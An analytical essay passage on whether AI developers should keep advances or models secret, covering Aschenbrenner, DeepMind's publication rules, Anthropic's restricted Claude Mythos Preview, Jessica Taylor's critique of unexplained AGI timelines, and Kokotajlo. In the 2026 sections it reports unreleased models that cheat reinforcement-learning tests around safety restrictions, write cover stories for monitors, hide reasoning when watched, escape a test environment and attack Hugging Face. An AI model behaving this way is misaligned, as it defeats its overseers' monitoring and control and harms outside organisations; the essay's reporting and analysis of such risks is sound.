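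Aschenbrenner measured the value of the secrets in computing power. He estimated that algorithms became about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, two years of unpublished advances would let a developer train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, and four years with a hundredth. He thought American controls on chip exports raised computing costs for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold. On these figures, it makes little sense to restrict the chips while leaving the methods unguarded. But the secrets are worth this much only if China cannot discover the methods independently, and Aschenbrenner simply expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default. He predicted that without better security these laboratories would irreversibly leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest.

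He thought weights would matter later, but he wanted companies to start protecting them immediately too. Security that could resist a determined state would need new hardware, new data centre designs and repeated testing. That would take years, and he expected AGI in three or four. He most feared that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just as the system became able to improve AI rapidly. China could then run the stolen model and catch up, even if it had been far behind.

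Aschenbrenner argued that a country that neglected security would, on the verge of AGI, have to either press ahead and let China steal the result or stop to build proper defences and risk losing its lead. He therefore thought that security had to come first and that AI safety depended on it. A developer with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on alignment at the most dangerous stage, but one with a lead of one or two months could not. Bostrom's 2017 example also used six months. Both arguments work only if the leader spends its lead on safety, and Aschenbrenner's chapter includes no mechanism to ensure that.

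Aschenbrenner argued for secrecy on the grounds that AGI was near, that states were competing to build it, and that terrorists or rogue states might steal a model and strip out its safeguards. He saw competition between companies as part of the problem. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may lose to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to neglect security. He thought the country would do better to progress at 90% of full speed and keep its lead than to progress at full speed and have everything stolen.

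The companies had already stopped publishing their advances, he wrote, so he was not asking them to publish less. But thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and employees talked at parties in San Francisco. He joked that the laboratories shared their discoveries with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. If he was right about the leaks, secrecy was keeping the work from academics and independent safety researchers but not from China, the rival that supposedly justified it.

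He thought the laboratories could do much better. Perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail. Trading firms keep their strategies secret, even though an employee could make them worthless by talking to a competitor for an hour. RAND, a research organisation that has studied how AI companies might protect such insights, was less encouraging because insights are far harder to contain than weights. A company can guard weights in one place, but insights are also in code, documents, conversations and employees' heads.

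Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and the results suggested that graphite could be used to sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually gave in. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made the same measurement badly and concluded that graphite would not work. With no published figure to check against, the German project chose heavy water instead, a choice that Aschenbrenner believed doomed the project.

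If that account is right, secrecy can matter a great deal when a rival is about to make a mistake. But it worked by leaving the rival's scientific error uncorrected, and it can also leave errors uncorrected among the people who keep the secret. If a laboratory misjudges whether its training method is safe, outsiders who have not seen the method cannot point out the error. Fermi's secret was also a single measurement known to a few people, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to protect a large and changing body of knowledge at several competing companies.

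### Government protection

Aschenbrenner did not believe that companies could resist a determined state alone. A security expert had estimated that even after a private company's crash programme to improve security, China would probably still be able to steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that more or less only a government project could reduce the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, pass security clearances, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave their jobs. The National Security Agency or a similar body would regularly test the defences by trying to break in.

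*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from outside government, warned that the components of American data centres come largely from foreign supply chains, and that China could have hidden means of surveillance or sabotage in them. Moving production to the United States would take years, "time we may not have". A short timeline therefore makes this kind of security harder to achieve as well as more urgent. The report did not reject a national project on these grounds, but said that the available protections involved hard trade-offs.

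A lockdown might also defeat part of its purpose. *Situational Awareness* accepts the friction of strict security in exchange for a lead that a developer can then use to work on safety. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, agrees that AI companies are a long way from being able to resist states, but predicts that reaching that level of security would greatly slow safety research as well as capabilities research. A researcher who has to get clearance before examining a model's internals loses time whether the aim is to make the model safer or more powerful. Whether a lockdown would leave more time for safety depends on how the lead it preserves compares with the safety work it delays. Aschenbrenner's 90% figure can't settle this, because it covers only the speed of progress in algorithms.

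### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Nine years after Hassabis warned Musk about openness, his laboratory, Google DeepMind, reportedly became less open, but for a different reason. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times described its new publication rules, citing seven current and former research scientists. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relayed that other papers could not be published at all.

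The scientists attributed this to competition. Google researchers had published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI and others had built their language models on it. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher from the same article who thought the company had come to care more about products than about publishing results for the general good.

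A six-month delay in publishing a new training method makes sense as protection against rivals. It could even serve Aschenbrenner's purpose, although it is too short to preserve a lead of a year or two. But the scientists also said DeepMind was reluctant to publish papers that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper showing that Gemini performs badly on some test doesn't help anyone build AGI, so none of the arguments about dangerous information apply to it. Hiding it protects Google's reputation and withholds results that customers and safety researchers would want to know.

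Outsiders also complained about what they might lose. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up, doubted that DeepMind would release another system as readily as it released AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Her company depends on other people's research, so she too had an interest in the matter.

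DeepMind said openly that it believed AGI might be near. Within days of the Financial Times article, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed a new DeepMind paper in his newsletter under the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030" (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 407*). He noted that DeepMind thought AI might come to automate AI research and took seriously the possibility of a system acting against its makers. None of the scientists, in their reported accounts, connected that forecast with the publication rules. The company was publishing its reasons for expecting AGI while withholding methods for commercial reasons, so a laboratory can evidently expect AGI soon without using that to justify secrecy.

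### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

When a company restricts a model for fear of misuse, even paying customers may be a danger. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful to release widely yet. Mint reported that Anthropic was particularly alarmed by the model's ability to find software flaws, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. Anthropic said the model had already found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that nobody had noticed for 27 years.

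Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Participants included Apple, CrowdStrike, Google and the Linux Foundation, which could use the model to repair their software before hackers got hold of anything similar. Mint expected Anthropic's rivals to develop models with comparable hacking skills sooner or later, so the restriction could only give the participants more time to prepare.

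The stated reason was misuse, and it depended on how soon other developers would catch up in one particular skill, not on whether AGI was near. The case for waiting is unusually clear because software companies can use the extra time to repair flaws, and they can count the ones they repair. Once they have repaired the worst flaws, there is less reason to continue the restriction. A company that withholds a model until the world is "ready for AGI" has no comparable test for when to release it.

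Anthropic also disclosed a great deal, restricting only access to the model. It announced that the model existed and what it could do, and gave the people who maintain important software a chance to act on the warning. Mint suggested that this might annoy the American government, which hoards software flaws that others haven't found for use against adversaries and could lose many of them if Glasswing succeeded.

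Competition still played some part. Anthropic had both built and tested the model, and stood to benefit if people thought it was far ahead of all earlier systems. The day before the announcement, the company had reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. It would pay for the first $100 million of Glasswing usage, after which participants would pay five times the price of its previous model, Opus. Mint also noted that Amodei had been OpenAI's research director when OpenAI held back GPT-2.

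Mint nevertheless thought the warning credible, partly because major software developers had joined, including Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI. Their participation is decent evidence because their engineers could check whether the model found real flaws. But a company would also join if it merely thought the claims might be true, because ignoring a real flaw is so dangerous. The flaws, once repaired and published, are better evidence than the list of participants.

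OpenAI left itself room for similar decisions in the principles it published in 2026, eight years after the Charter. It said it could imagine periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* interpreted as reserving the right to restrict access to its models. The principles gave less prominence to the nearness of AGI, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* counted two mentions of AGI, compared with twelve in the Charter. OpenAI also reaffirmed its strategy of *iterative deployment*, releasing successive models so that society can deal with each level of ability as it comes. This argument for release becomes stronger as the models improve, because the public has more to adjust to.

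### Models that may never reach the public

By November 2026 some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies should release their best models at all. Mills (2026) reported the debate for Axios on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Axios did not name the employees. Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same story, though many of them may have been repeating what the same few colleagues told them.

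The sources told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said the models had made rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, but had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. In internal tests, they said, the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

The sources described two causes. The first was that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch this by having models write out their reasoning step by step. The second was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher feared that models smarter than people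 would "be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would stop working.

Some of these claims fit what was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Unreleased models had also taken part in hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping from an OpenAI test environment. The public therefore had good reason to believe that powerful unreleased models existed and that at least one company had lost control of some of them. The claims about hidden reasoning are harder to assess. Inc. Russia observed that the companies do not publish these models' characteristics, so nobody can independently judge how serious the threats are.

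The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third possibility was to keep the most capable models inside the companies. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, outsiders might then get limited access through products for business, science or mathematics. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) noted that the companies had made no formal decision to stop releasing models.

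OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

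Anthropic's reply is correct, and it matters to the argument that dangerous models should stay secret. Keeping a model internal stops customers from misusing it, but the model can still misbehave while employees train, test or use it, which was the danger that most worried the sources. For example, unwire.hk reported that an unreleased research model at OpenAI broke through the barriers separating it from outside networks, and that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI has since required developers to isolate the training of frontier models from the internet, and has built a system called Control Room to monitor and stop tasks that models run inside the company. Precautions like these address the danger whether or not a model is released to the public.

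Internal use could also bring AGI nearer. The companies already use their models to write code and help with research. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* raised the worry of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human help, leaving researchers less time to evaluate each one. Nobody had achieved this in full. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would lose only sales, and could still use the model for the work most likely to hasten AGI. Outsiders would learn less about the model, and iterative deployment would end.

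The employees therefore wanted to restrict release because they worried about loss of control and, to a lesser extent, because they thought AGI was near. Axios did not report that they wanted to protect methods from rivals. Their argument also allows laboratories to disclose what the models can do. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and someone could agree with him and still think that nobody should release the models.

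OpenAI had moved towards disclosure two days before the article appeared, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay proposing that the industry agree on common limits, and that developers go beyond them only if they understood how their models behaved. He included figures on OpenAI's progress in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) that the company was providing "a lot of transparency" in the hope of such an agreement. OpenAI had cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's training in 2023, but it was now publishing training figures for the sake of safety, because companies cannot agree to a common limit without knowing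 how close each of them is to it.

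## Critics who call the claims self-serving and impossible to check

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI two years earlier, published *The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay about people who say AGI is near and won't explain why. She began with an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret, and that it kept them secret because anyone who heard them could build AGI sooner. When she described this to a colleague, he called it a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

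At least one reader guessed that she meant MIRI, although MIRI's published policy did not cover forecasts. Her essay does not confirm the guess, and a MIRI employee who commented on it could not tell whether the guess was right.

Taylor thought money helped to explain why people predicted that AGI would come soon. Founders who ask for a large sum have to claim that their project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is possible soon, so optimistic founders raise more than cautious ones. She also described private conversations in which people argued that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI without making it safe, so their own side had to build it first and discuss its strategy in private. Such a warning is also an argument for giving the people who make it money and permission to build AGI themselves. She thought these fears rested more on frightening stories than on evidence.

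Her essay is more modest than its title. She accepted that deep learning was a major advance and might change the world substantially within 20 years. She was not certain that AGI was more than 20 years away, and she thought it possible, though unlikely, that some researchers had private evidence. She blamed motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely believe what it suits them to believe, and did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying.

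She also said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if the technical arguments had convinced her that AGI was near. She mostly left the case against those arguments to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. So a reader who finds them stronger than she did has less reason to look for a hidden motive behind them.

### Earlier exaggerations

Taylor supported her claim about incentives with the example of the Human Brain Project. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project later won European Union funding that Taylor put at 1.3 billion euros, but it did not produce a simulated brain. She wrote that people widely considered it a failure by 2013, which is doubtful because the European Commission only chose it for funding that January. The example still shows that a bold prediction did not stop a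 project from raising a great deal of money.

Her example of an "AI gap" is closer to the argument about rivals. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to create artificial intelligence by running logic programs on many processors at once. It spent about $400 million. A 1992 New York Times article, which Taylor quoted, reported that the project was ending without having met many of its goals, although its engineers had built working prototypes with up to 1,000 processors. The project had frightened Americans. Partly in response, American computer companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department started its own large programme. Some American computer scientists told the newspaper privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get more government money. The project's director also complained that outsiders had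 exaggerated its aims.

This is decent evidence that researchers sometimes exaggerate a rival's progress to raise funds, although the people who admitted it were anonymous and said only "perhaps". It is not an example of secret reasons, however, because Japan had announced its goals and everyone could see when it missed them. If an organisation gives a date but hides its reasons, nobody can show that it is wrong until the date has passed.

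Taylor also cited the *missile gap*, the false Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. She called it a lie by the US Air Force. A reader objected that the source she linked described mistaken intelligence and politicians who exploited it. If the reader is right, the missile gap is a better example of her theory of sincere but convenient error than of a lie.

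These examples are all false alarms, so they cannot be used to estimate how often alarms are false. Leo Szilard also feared a rival and wanted secrecy when he warned Enrico Fermi against publishing the graphite measurements, and he was right that a chain reaction was possible.

### Dreyfus and Marcus

Taylor argued that AI researchers also punish people who doubt them. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND that attacked the field's ambitions. Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher, dismissed a third of it as gossip. Herbert Simon, another leading researcher, accused Dreyfus of using RAND's name to lend weight to garbage. Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues at MIT did not dare be seen having lunch with him. The exception was Joseph Weizenbaum, creator of the early chatbot ELIZA, who disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point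 of eating with him in public.

Marcus's case is more recent and less clear. He had argued since 2012 that deep learning lacked ways to represent causes and abstract ideas. In 2018 he posted on Twitter a remark in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, seemed to agree with him. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton replied that saying something louder is not the same as saying it first, and asked for concrete solutions. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, said the difference was that he and his colleagues were trying to fix the problem. A DeepMind researcher suggested that Marcus should argue his position at scientific conferences rather than in the New Yorker.

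Taylor pointed out that if a critic of one route to AGI must propose another, every acceptable criticism comes with a new reason to expect AGI. She was right that a criticism can be correct even if the critic has nothing better to offer.

But Marcus's opponents were poor examples of people promoting short timelines. LeCun had repeatedly told the public that researchers were very far from building truly intelligent machines. Lipton wrote to Taylor that she had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical of near AGI than Marcus was. She added a note linking to his reply, and another explaining that she was criticising the standards these people applied to Marcus, whatever their own forecasts. That distinction is fair, but there is little evidence that the standards shortened anyone's forecast, since the people applying them had long forecasts themselves.

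### The survey of technology executives

At the end of her essay, Taylor wrote that 73% of technology executives believed AGI would arrive within ten years. She took this as a sign that many people had been duped. The figure almost certainly comes from Edelman (2019), a public relations company's survey that gives the same percentage for the same group and period.

Edelman asked about the "singularity", which it described as the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. That suggests something beyond AGI, although Edelman treated the two as the same in its conclusion. Its announcement, *Respondents See Benefits but Think AI Will Benefit the Wealthy*, called the respondents "senior tech executives with a front row seat" on AI. All 300 worked in technology roles, and half were directors or senior managers, whom Edelman classed as mid-level. Edelman excluded anyone slow to try new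 products. When asked which technologies use AI, only 41% of respondents chose neural networks, the basis of deep learning, and Edelman said the executives' knowledge of AI might be limited.

Nearly half of the executives expected the singularity within five years, by the summer of 2023, and they were wrong. Edelman pointed out that their forecast was decades earlier than most AI experts expected, citing a survey in which experts gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050.

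Taylor was right to distrust the 73%, but the figure barely supports her theory. As far as anyone knows, these managers had no secret evidence, and Edelman didn't indicate that they were raising money for AGI projects. Enthusiasm for new technology explains their answers just as well.

### Scott Alexander's objections

The blogger Scott Alexander made the most detailed reply in the comments. He objected to the words "lie" and "scam" for what Taylor called unconscious bias. He wrote that she would probably be offended if he called her a liar who was trying to scam her readers, then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, like everybody else. He developed the point in a separate essay, *Against Lie Inflation*. Taylor answered that she didn't know how conscious the fraudster Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way.

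Madoff's investors lost their money whatever he was thinking, so Taylor has a point about harm. But whether a forecaster is lying or biased matters to someone deciding whether to believe the forecast, because a liar knows the evidence is bad, while a biased forecaster may have good evidence and overrate it. If the evidence is good but overrated, the sensible response is to give the forecast less weight without rejecting it.

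Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines. But most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of those Taylor criticised were professors. Another reader replied that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice about it. This is a good answer, and it applies to MIRI, which depended on donors who feared AGI. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because it attributes a motive to nearly everyone.

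Alexander mainly objected that Taylor had looked for bias in only one direction. He compared her essay to one that listed reasons people might be biased towards the Democratic Party and never asked whether similar biases favoured the Republicans. Other readers suggested some reasons people might be biased towards long timelines. Several of the most famous AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, were saying publicly at the time that AGI was far away. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, were afraid of losing their credibility again. And a scientist who says that AGI is remote but that narrower AI will be hugely profitable can attract money without answering questions about danger.

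Taylor replied that she could not honestly have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. She said that courts hear cases even though a lawyer can argue for anything, because some cases are stronger than others. But a court hears both sides before it decides. Taylor gave good reasons to believe that some pressures push forecasts earlier, but Alexander was right that she had not shown which way the pressures push on balance. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would produce at least some evidence.

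Six years after the essay appeared, one commenter admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The commenter thought that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it, whatever their incentives. This does not settle whether AGI will arrive by 2039, the end of the 20 years in the original claim, but it does show the limits of arguing from motives, because people with an interest in making a claim may also be correct.

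### When the reasons really are dangerous

Another reply came from a MIRI employee who posts as Vaniver and stressed that the views were personal. Vaniver accepted that the executives' forecasts were inflated but thought it unreasonable to conclude that people should discuss everything about dangerous technology openly. In Vaniver's view, physicists who had private reasons to think nuclear weapons were possible were sensible to keep quiet. Similarly, a researcher might expect AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together. To explain the forecast, the researcher has to name the techniques, and somebody may then combine them.

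Vaniver also pointed out that people can act on short timelines without thinking them likely. A patient who has a 5% chance of Lyme disease may be wise to start treatment at once. Similarly, a group that sees only a small chance of AGI within ten years may spend most of its effort preparing for it, because that work can't wait. Outsiders may then wrongly conclude that the group expects AGI that soon.

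Secrecy can also distort the public debate. One reader imagined a woman called Alice who won't discuss biological weapons because terrorists might learn from her. Someone else writes that such weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures waste money. Alice could refute this by explaining how to use them, but she stays silent, so the public hears only the reassuring side. If some researchers really do have reasons for expecting AGI soon that are too dangerous to share, the published arguments will make AGI look further away than it is.

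Taylor agreed that people often have good reason to hide technical details, but thought they should discuss strategy openly. She argued that if the public acts foolishly about AI, the cause is bad beliefs about strategy, which secrecy does not improve. Vaniver replied that strategy can reveal technical facts, and gave the Space Shuttle as an example. The United States justified it with savings that plainly did not add up, so Soviet planners assumed it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready. No such use existed, but if one had, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew.

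Another reader proposed a compromise in which forecasters publish a full probability distribution, say roughly how much of it rests on technical ideas that must stay private, and explain the rest. The reader argued that without even this much openness, researchers are more likely to be wrong, they waste time rediscovering one another's arguments, and other scientists take the field less seriously. The reader added that secret forecasts about something so hard to predict are usually wrong, and that a mistaken idea about how to build AGI does little harm if it gets out. This last argument is the weakest, because the few ideas that are right are the ones most worth hiding.

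### What an unexplained claim is worth

Whether an unexplained claim is any use as evidence depends on how often people would make it if it were false.

Imagine 100 organisations in separate worlds, and suppose that before any of them speaks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. In 20 of the worlds, then, it is near. If an organisation would announce this 90% of the time when it is true, 18 of those 20 make the claim. If funding and fear would lead it to make the same announcement 60% of the time when it is false, 48 of the other 80 make it too. A listener who hears the claim is in one of 66 worlds, and it is true in 18 of them:

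(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The announcement has raised the probability from 20% to only 27%. If organisations made the claim just 10% of the time when it was false, 8 of the 80 would make it, and the probability would rise to 18/26, or about 69%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement between Taylor, who thought false claims were common, and Alexander, who thought she had not shown this.

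The same reasoning applies to a refusal to give reasons. Suppose every organisation whose claim is true has good evidence, and half of them could publish something persuasive without revealing anything dangerous. Organisations whose claims are false have nothing to publish. That leaves 9 true claims and 48 false ones without reasons, so an unexplained claim has only about a 16% chance of being true (9 in 57). The listener ends up slightly less convinced than before anyone made a claim. If the danger is so great that none of the 18 could safely publish anything, the lack of reasons isn't evidence either way, and the probability stays at 27%.

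Withholding the reasons for a claim weakens it to the extent that an honest organisation could have shown something to support it. It doesn't refute the claim, because some organisations that withhold their reasons are telling the truth. One reader with no connection to MIRI thought it unfair to penalise these organisations, since a researcher may be unable even to explain why the subject is dangerous. Taylor found that hard to believe. She said a researcher could argue from historical or hypothetical cases, or show the evidence to a third person whom both sides trust.

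Critics sometimes call published forecasts uncheckable too. internetofbugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, objects that people who predict superintelligence move the date whenever they are wrong. The example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario whose writers said their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published it and had since lengthened again. But forecasters ought to revise their estimates when new evidence arrives, and these forecasters announced the change. The complaint would be fair against someone who kept moving the date without saying what result would count against the forecast. Moving the date is a much smaller problem than keeping the reasons secret, because anyone can read published reasons and look for mistakes.

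### Danger warnings as marketing

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, some researchers suspected it was seeking publicity. By September 2026, people were saying something similar about the whole industry. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for a slower race to build superhuman AI. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* summed up the cynical reading as a sales pitch: "Our product could destroy the world; imagine what it can do for your KPIs."

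Others suspected the companies of wanting protection. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a laboratory that wants to slow down can do so without anyone's permission. He saw requests for government intervention as attempts to shield the leading firms from competition. Aiden Gomez, the founder of Cohere, asked whether a few dominant firms should set safety standards for the whole world. He has an interest too, because Cohere is a smaller AI company that competes with those firms. Amodei argued that the companies need at least a waiver from competition law, because the authorities might otherwise treat a joint slowdown as collusion.

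Sacks's point is weaker than it looks, because asking for a joint slowdown is poor evidence of whether a company is sincere. A company that fears losing its lead can sincerely want one and still refuse to slow down first, but a company that only wanted protection would make the same request.

Hindustan Times replied to the cynics that the warnings were growing in line with the risk. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, other laboratories' systems had attacked outside organisations, and Britain's AI Security Institute had accidentally launched an attack while testing a frontier model. A company can't invent a break-in at another company or a mistake by a government body as easily as it can issue a false warning. In the calculation above, the chance of someone making such claims if they were false is therefore low.

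Some of the warnings also came from people with little to gain commercially. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but it is hard to see how his statement would help promote the company.

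The incidents make it possible to check at least the claim that developers sometimes lose control of the systems they already have. They provide much less evidence about Hubinger's figure or when AGI will arrive. They also don't rule out a commercial motive, since a company can report a real danger and still benefit from the attention.

### Doubting both nearness and restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the case for restriction on grounds that don't depend on anyone's motives. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. It distinguished progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products and the even slower work of getting people and institutions to use them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors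 until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. A laboratory might therefore make rapid progress on tests while the economy changes gradually.

A follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), argues that no particular level of ability would bring sudden effects. This challenges premise 1 of the case for secrecy. On this view, even if a company announced AGI next year and met its own definition, the world would not be expected to change at once, so the date would matter much less than advocates of secrecy suppose.

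They were especially critical of *nonproliferation*, policies that limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on releasing model weights. They thought such limits would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. They also thought the limits would concentrate AI in a few companies, so many users would share the same weaknesses. If a dangerous ability spread anyway, a society that had relied on containing it would have prepared few defences.

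They preferred *resilience*, their term for strengthening the places where harm would occur. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email service can check the messages it delivers for signs of fraud. Defences like this work whichever model the fraudster used, including one its developer never meant to release.

Their argument is strong against a permanent ban on open weights, which governments would have to enforce around the world. It is weaker against a laboratory that keeps a training method secret for six months, because only the laboratory has to enforce that. A short restriction can even improve resilience, which was Anthropic's aim in restricting Claude Mythos Preview.

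Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that nonproliferation looks far more attractive to someone who expects superintelligence. Resilience takes time to build. Email services can adapt to better fraud over several years, but they might not if AI went from ordinary assistant to superhuman hacker in a few months. Their argument against restriction therefore depends partly on their view that change will be slow.

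The incidents of 2026 partly fit their view. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei all but admitted that the companies could have avoided the summer's break-ins. An outside contractor had told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation but had left them connected to the internet. Amodei wanted AI companies to learn from commercial aviation, which became safe through careful routine, and people who see AI as a normal technology could argue much the same. Two other cases are harder to reconcile with that view. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face knowing that the target was real, and in some tests GPT-6 Astra hid more of its reasoning when it knew that people were monitoring it, a problem aviation engineers have never faced when inspecting aircraft.

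## Those who think a near AGI calls for more openness

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restriction partly because they expect AI to change the world slowly. Other critics of secrecy expect AGI within a few years and oppose secrecy for that reason. They accept premise 1 but reject premise 4, that withholding information does more good than harm. If a company is about to build something that could escape its control, or give its executives power over everyone else, these critics want other people to know in time to do something about it.

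Those who want more openness disagree about how much companies should disclose. Some want companies to publish only what their internal models can do and why they think the models are safe. Others want companies to release the models, or even publish their training methods.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as AGI approached. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. In his April 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he thought there was a good chance that somebody would train AGI before the end of the decade. By AGI he meant a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, a higher standard than matching skilled people at nearly all of them.

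Kokotajlo expected that the first company to reach AGI would keep it secret by default. Companies already use new models internally before they release them, and an AGI project's leaders would have reasons to prolong that period. An announcement might cause a public backlash and spur competitors. Meanwhile, the company could use the system to automate its research and build more capable successors.

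A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of the company's leaders, and perhaps some executive branch officials, would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Most AI safety experts would not know there was anything to examine.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Suppose a training method has a subtle flaw, and each of 30 insiders has a 2% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If 10,000 outsiders also look, each with only a 1 in 2,000 chance because they know less, the chance that at least one outsider notices is over 99%. In reality people miss the same things for the same reasons, so the benefit would be smaller. Somebody at the company would also have to pick out the one correct warning from many mistaken ones. But outsiders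 would add nothing only if insiders were far better at noticing flaws.

Kokotajlo's other main objection applies even if the safety work succeeds. A system that outperforms every human expert and reliably obeys its makers gives enormous power to whoever instructs it. If only some executives and officials know about it, legislators, courts and voters cannot object to how they use it. Advocates of secrecy want to keep AGI from people who can't be trusted with it, but on this argument secrecy also removes the usual ways of checking whether the people who control it can be trusted.

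One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that a company would tell even the government about AGI. The reader thought officials might threaten a company that kept them informed so that they could use its AI for their own purposes, and that a company might therefore prefer to risk their finding out later. This is one person's guess about how executives would reason, but if it is right, even fewer people would know about AGI than Kokotajlo feared.

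Kokotajlo once thought openness was the greater danger because it would intensify the race and a developer who neglected safety would win, a worry close to Bostrom's in 2017. He changed his mind because he came to expect rivals to race about as hard as they could whatever the leader announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep the American public uninformed, much as the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

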